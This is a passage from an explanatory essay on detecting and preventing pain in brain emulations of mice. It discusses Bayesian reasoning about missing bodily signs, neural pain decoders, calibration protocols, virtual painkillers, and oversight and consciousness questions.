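But leaving out the body isn't reliably kinder. Some bodily feedback ends unpleasant states. Nutrients keep hunger neurons quiet after a meal, and corticosterone helps to end the stress response. An emulation without these signals might stay hungry or agitated for longer than a living mouse would.

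Engineers could try to include the feedback that calms the brain and leave out the feedback that causes distress. They could simulate digestion and blood pressure, for example, but not cytokines or the build-up of carbon dioxide that causes panic. They could also keep the simulated mouse's weight above a safe minimum. Corticosterone is harder to classify, because it restrains CRH neurons but can also increase anxiety. Letting it vary within the range of a healthy, undisturbed mouse would be a sensible compromise.

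This selective body would probably be the best choice for an experiment on vision or memory, but it would be much less useful for research on pain or illness. Zanichelli and colleagues list rapid testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments among the reasons to build emulations, and an emulated mouse that can't become inflamed is a poor test of a drug for inflammatory pain. To test such a drug realistically, researchers would have to restore the signals that make inflammation hurt. If emulations can suffer, those most useful for testing painkillers may also suffer most.

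## How could distress be detected without bodily signs?

A brain-only emulation of a mouse has no heart, so an observer who checks it for a racing heart will find none, whether or not the mouse is in pain. If the chance that it is in pain was 50% before the check, it is still 50% afterward.

A hypothetical test of brain activity might detect 80% of animals in pain and give a false alarm in 20% of the others. Among 100 emulated mice, half of them in pain, 10 of the mice in pain and 40 of the others would test negative. A negative result would therefore lower the chance that a mouse is in pain from 50% to 20% (10 in 50).

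Both answers come from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the chance of pain before the test, *s* is the share of animals in pain that the test detects and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then the chance of pain after a negative result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

For a marker that cannot occur, *s* and *f* are both 0, and the formula gives *p* again, whatever *p* was.

A second negative result from a different test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, would lower the chance of distress from 20% to about 6%. Repeating the first test on an identical copy of the mouse would not, because any error would probably recur.

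### Stopping rules that never apply

A laboratory that switches from living mice to bodiless emulated ones might keep its old protocol, including a weight-loss limit that the emulated mice could never reach.

Rules that combine several signs can fail too. An emulated mouse would never meet the endpoint for infected mice that requires both weight loss and visible illness, even if its virtual body looked extremely ill, because it can't lose weight. Score sheets fail less obviously. Suppose a sheet gives up to 3 points for each of five signs, two of which are weight and temperature, and the experiment stops at 10 points. An emulated mouse always scores 0 on those two, so it can score at most 9, which is too low to stop the experiment.

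If an emulation has no simulated body, researchers should record heart rate, stress hormones and other bodily signs as "not measurable" instead of "normal", and set a new threshold for the signs that remain. They could also limit how long a brain-based measure of distress may stay high. A maximum length for each run would offer some protection if that measure missed distress.

The threshold for stopping can be lower than for a living animal. Researchers can pause an emulation and save its state, so a false alarm costs some time but not the animal's life. If *H* is the harm of continuing while the mouse is in pain and *C* is the cost of an unnecessary pause, pausing is better when the chance of pain is above

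*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is nine times *C*, researchers should pause whenever the chance is above 10%. In the invented example, even a negative result leaves the chance at 20%, so it would not justify continuing. Pausing does not undo suffering, though, and a mouse restarted from the same state would still be in pain. Researchers would have to treat the pain before restarting it or go back to a state saved before the injury.

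### Decoding pain from the human brain

The activity of the CRH neurons and the brain's commands to the heart are obvious things to monitor, but both also change for reasons other than pain. A decoder can combine them with activity elsewhere in the brain. Decoders are statistical formulas, fitted to past recordings, that estimate from brain activity what a person or animal is feeling or doing.

*First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues, 2023) describes decoders fitted to brain recordings from four people with severe chronic pain. Three had pain after a stroke and one had phantom limb pain, according to UCSF's *Has Science Cracked the Code on Chronic Pain?* (2023). Surgeons implanted electrodes in two regions at the front of the brain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex. For about three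 to six months, the patients rated their pain several times a day and made a brain recording with each rating.

The decoders were poor at predicting the exact intensity of pain on a scale from 0 to 10, but better at deciding whether a rating was above or below the patient's own median. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a decoder gives a higher score to a randomly chosen high-pain recording than to a randomly chosen low-pain one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1. The best decoders for the four patients had AUCs of 0.67, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.85. They detected 62% to 84% of high-pain states and 56% to 82% of low-pain ones, so the invented test above is close to the best of these results.

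This is impressive for a few electrodes, but "low" pain was still severe for these patients, whose ratings averaged 7.8, so the decoders were distinguishing severe pain from worse pain. Someone monitoring an emulated mouse needs to distinguish pain from no pain. That may be easier, but these recordings can't show whether it is.

The most useful features of brain activity also differed between patients, so each needed a separate decoder. Shirvalkar and colleagues caused brief pain by heating the skin, but could decode it in only two patients, with AUCs of about 0.74. A decoder fitted to chronic pain worked for brief pain in only one patient. An emulation might therefore need several decoders, and a mouse can't give the pain ratings needed to fit them.

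### Decoding pain from the mouse brain

Mice can't rate their pain, so researchers have to use behaviour or treatment instead. In the preprint *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used a program to track 20 points on each mouse's body and sort its behaviour into six types, such as walking, grooming and licking a hind paw. They then looked for patterns in how the mice switched between these behaviours. One pattern became more common after injections of formalin or capsaicin (the substance that makes chillies burn), and less common as the dose of morphine rose.

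The team also recorded individual neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of five mice through miniature microscopes on their heads. A decoder could use the activity of these neurons to predict what a mouse was doing more accurately than chance. But the decoder predicts behaviour, and linking it to pain requires assuming that a mouse licks its paw because the paw hurts.

In another experiment, Oswell and colleagues followed nine mice with nerve injuries and nine uninjured mice for three weeks. The injury made decoding less accurate. A decoder fitted to healthy animals could therefore fail in animals with lasting pain, which most need monitoring.

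Researchers can also use painkillers to identify the relevant activity. Kissinger, O'neil and colleagues (2024), in *Distinctive neurophysiological signatures of analgesia after inflammatory pain in the ACC*, looked for changes in the anterior cingulate cortex that accompany pain relief in freely moving mice. But as with heart rate, these changes may be side effects of the drug. Morphine also changed Oswell's behavioural pain score in uninjured mice. Simply adding up activity could mislead too, because nitrous oxide makes pain less unpleasant for patients yet increases activity in the anterior cingulate cortex of mice.

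### False alarms and other kinds of distress

The brain regions that respond to pain also respond to other things, according to *Principles of nociceptive coding in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2023). Scans show activity in these regions when people notice any striking stimulus, and even in people born unable to feel pain, according to *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia*. The same paper cites evidence that a decoder can predict brief pain from activity in the visual cortex alone, which receives no direct signals from injured tissue. That decoder may have detected attention or alertness.

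Individual neurons are more selective. In Oswell and colleagues' mice, only 6% of the cingulate neurons excited by either painful heat or sugar water responded to both. The overlap between painful heat and bitter quinine was 13%, compared with roughly 11% to 20% between different harmful stimuli. So the neurons separate pain from pleasure better than from a nasty taste. An emulation would let researchers read every neuron in the region, which might make it easier to tell pain from a nasty taste.

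If a pain decoder responds to fear, it is wrong about pain but right about distress, so an observer who wants to protect the mouse should take the result seriously. A missed case is more worrying, and a pain decoder could easily miss a mouse that is in no pain but has stopped enjoying anything. This loss of pleasure is called anhedonia, and *Identifying and modulating neural signatures of stress susceptibility and resilience* describes relevant recordings from the amygdala and hippocampus of mice. In one analysis, a decoder that combined several features of hippocampal activity distinguished periods with and without a drug, although no single feature differed significantly. This shows how sensitive decoders can be, but the decoder may have detected the drug rather than an improvement in how the mice felt.

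### A calibration protocol

To find out how well a decoder works, researchers would need to test it in living mice first. A reasonable protocol would have five steps:

1. Record heart rate and temperature by telemetry, together with the activity of as many neurons as possible, in the same living mice.
2. Record each mouse at rest, after an injury with and without a painkiller, and after the painkiller alone. Include fear, illness and exciting events that mice seek out, such as wheel running.
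3. Fit the decoder to brain activity alone, using the treatments and the animals' choices as evidence of how they felt.
4. Test it on mice that played no part in the fitting.
5. Change the animals' bodily feedback and test the same decoder again.

Researchers already combine brain scans with bodily measurements in people. *Anterior insular co-activation patterns associated with stress markers in chronic primary pain* compares brain scans, cortisol and pain sensitivity in 30 patients and 30 healthy people.

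Heart rate should not be the evidence of pain in step 3, because the result would be a heart rate decoder, with all the faults of heart rate as a sign of pain. Telemetry is still useful for checking whether the decoder can detect pain in a mouse whose heart rate is normal. The hardest part of step 2 may be getting permission to leave injured mice without painkillers, which the authorities refused to give Leitner and colleagues.

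Step 4 needs more animals than most recording experiments use. If a decoder detected pain in 16 of 20 mice, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. With five mice, the interval would be much wider.

For step 5, researchers could pace the heart with light, cut the sensory fibres from the gut, or replace the adrenal glands with a constant dose of corticosterone. Other teams have already done each of these in rodents. But researchers can't remove all bodily feedback from an awake mouse, so even a decoder that passed every test might not work in a brain-only emulation, which gets no bodily feedback.

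### Why a decoder could fail without a body

In a living mouse, some of the brain activity that accompanies pain comes from the body's response to the pain. Suppose a decoder adds the activity of neurons that respond to an injury (*a*) and neurons that respond to the heartbeat (*b*), and outputs "pain" when *a* + *b* is above 8, a number invented for this example.

| | *a* | *b* | Total | Decoder's result |
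|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living mouse, comfortable | 2 | 2 | 4 | No pain |
| Living mouse, in pain | 6 | 6 | 12 | Pain |
| Emulation with silent heart neurons, in pain | 6 | 0 | 6 | No pain |
| Emulation reacting as if to blood loss, comfortable | 2 | 9 | 11 | Pain |

The lack of a body can therefore cause a decoder to miss pain or to detect pain that isn't there, depending on how the brain responds to the lost signals. A decoder that used only *a* would be right in all four cases, but researchers would need tests like those in step 5 to know which neurons to leave out.

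Movement also makes it harder to detect pain from brain activity. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports that activity in this region partly reflects a mouse's movements. A decoder that relies on the activity that accompanies paw licking may therefore miss pain in an emulated mouse with no body.

A test can lose much of its accuracy without the observer noticing. If the invented test's sensitivity fell from 80% to 30% in a brain-only emulation, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, a negative result would lower the chance of pain only from 50% to 47%. An observer who still trusted the old figures would put the chance at 20%.

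Linssen and Koene (2025) say in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that brain models may not make useful predictions outside the conditions they were built for. They want legal and ethical standards to include a minimum set of tests comparing an emulation with the original. They emphasise skills, but an emulated mouse could run a maze as well as the original while feeling much worse. The tests should therefore also compare how the two respond to injury and to painkillers.

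Researchers could check a decoder by giving the emulation a simulated body, confirming that the decoder works as it does in living mice, and then disconnecting one bodily signal at a time. If the decoder indicates pain as soon as the blood pressure signal disappears, losing the signal may have distressed the emulated mouse, or it may only have disrupted the decoder.

A place preference test could help distinguish these explanations. If the mouse has virtual limbs, researchers could restore the signal in one of two virtual rooms. If the mouse consistently preferred that room, this would suggest that the loss is unpleasant. If it showed no preference, this would be weaker evidence of comfort, because the mouse might not have learned which room restores the signal.

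### Treating pain nobody has detected

Sandberg (2014) proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that we treat an emulated animal like the original, which he calls a "principle of analogy". Under this principle, we don't need a way to detect pain in an emulated mouse to conclude that pinching its tail is cruel if doing so to a living mouse is.

The principle is most useful where bodily signs are missing, because it relies on what researchers do to the mouse. If a living mouse would need a painkiller for an operation, an emulated mouse should get one for the simulated operation too, even if every measurement looks normal.

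The principle is less clear about leaving out the body. Laboratories need permission to cut a living rat's pressure-sensing nerves or remove its adrenal glands. Creating an emulation without signals from those nerves and glands has some of the same effects on the brain, so by analogy it should count as a procedure that needs its own justification, even if the experiment only tests vision. The original mouse is also an imperfect guide to how bad the emulation's experience could be, because a brain that has lost all its bodily signals might suffer in ways that no living mouse does.

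Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out their pain systems, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Engineers have at least three ways to make such a painkiller:

- Block the simulated nerve fibres that carry signals from the injury, as a local anaesthetic does. Researchers could confirm that no signal arrives, but this would not relieve distress that starts in the brain.
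- Imitate an opioid by changing how neurons with opioid receptors behave. The model would need to show which neurons have those receptors, and many models would not.
- Silence a chosen group of neurons involved in the unpleasantness of pain.

Oswell and colleagues tested the third approach in living mice. They used a gene therapy that let them silence opioid-sensitive neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex with a drug. Silencing these neurons reproduced morphine's pain relief in mice with nerve injuries, without changing how sensitive the mice were to harmful stimuli. But Roger, the man who lost almost all of his anterior cingulate, still found ice water extremely unpleasant, so silencing that region might not be enough.

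A virtual painkiller can also make the test for pain unreliable. If engineers silence the neurons that the decoder reads, its output will indicate relief whether or not the mouse feels any, so the decoder has to use neurons that the painkiller does not act on. A preference test would help here too. The gene therapy did not seem rewarding to uninjured mice. So if an injured emulated mouse chose a room where the same neurons were silenced and an uninjured one did not, the likely reason would be pain relief.

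A brain-only emulation has no lungs or gut, so a virtual opioid couldn't suffocate or constipate it. Researchers could give virtual painkillers whenever there was a reasonable chance of pain, except in experiments where the drug would spoil the result. In rats, researchers have already linked a decoder of harmful stimuli to brain stimulation that reduces pain automatically, and they could do the same in an emulation with a virtual painkiller. This would protect the emulation only from pain that the decoder detected.

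### Who would check?

An emulated mouse depends entirely on its owner, who can withhold anything it needs. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that whether people may create such a being depends largely on whether institutions can stop others from abusing this power. He considers licensing people who create emulations, monitoring how they treat the emulations, and punishing abuse.

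Chomanski doubts that a central authority would do this well, because officials can be self-interested or too ignorant to help. He finds little solid evidence that research review boards protect human and animal subjects. Extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulations might not help emulated mice, since the act excludes the rats and mice most often used in research.

For emulated people, Chomanski prefers competing protection agencies, which the emulations would pay and could leave if the service was bad. Since a mouse can't sign a contract or complain, he suggests that outsiders could sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse but also give them a reason to hope for it. Chomanski thinks companies that insure creators against such lawsuits might limit the problem.

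Monitoring and lawsuits both need evidence, but outsiders can see few signs of distress in an emulated mouse without a body. An inspector may notice a thin mouse with a ruffled coat in an animal house, but would see only computers in a data centre, where the owner controls any records of what the emulation went through. If the rules penalised only measured distress, owners could comply most easily by not measuring it.

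Licences could therefore require owners to store brain activity and let independent experts apply their own decoders to it. Recording whether each of a mouse's 70 million neurons fired in every millisecond would take almost 9 gigabytes a second without compression. Recording 10,000 selected neurons would take about 100 gigabytes a day, which is manageable. Storing only the starting state and inputs would take even less space, but an inspector would have to rerun the experiment to examine it, which might cause the same suffering again. If an owner had kept no records, a court could presume that the mouse was distressed.

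### What if emulations feel nothing?

All these precautions would be unnecessary if emulations had no feelings. Chomanski describes an objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the brain's hardware, such as the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation could then reproduce every signal involved in pain without feeling any. The view that feeling requires a living body leads to the same conclusion.

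The chance that a particular emulation is suffering is *qr*, where *q* is the chance that emulations can feel anything and *r* is the chance that this one is in a state that would be painful if they can. If *q* is 10% and *r* is 50%, the chance of suffering is 5%. The invented brain test would change *r*, raising the chance of suffering to 8% or lowering it to 2%. The missing heart rate would leave it at 5%, so even someone who doubts that emulations can feel has no reason to find the lack of bodily signs reassuring.

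*The Mousing Problem*, a preprint from March 2026, claims that emulation turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into one of measurement. At most, measurement could show whether an emulation has the brain activity associated with distress. An accurate emulation would have the same brain activity whether or not it could feel, so no decoder could determine whether it feels anything.

A low *q* is also less reassuring when there are many emulations. If a laboratory runs 1,000 emulated mice through a painful experiment and they all use the same kind of model, probably either all of them can feel or none can. With a *q* of 10%, the laboratory is therefore taking a 10% risk of hurting every mouse, rather than hurting about 100 of them.

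Sandberg told Live Science that answering the question may require an emulated person whom researchers could ask about consciousness and pain. That person's answer would be hard to interpret, because an accurate copy of someone who would say "yes" should say "yes" even if it felt nothing. An emulated person could be more helpful about *r*, by describing what changed when engineers disconnected a simulated heart or removed a hormone. Researchers could compare those descriptions with the decoder's results, which they can't do with mice. But they would first have to create an emulated person and risk making that person suffer.
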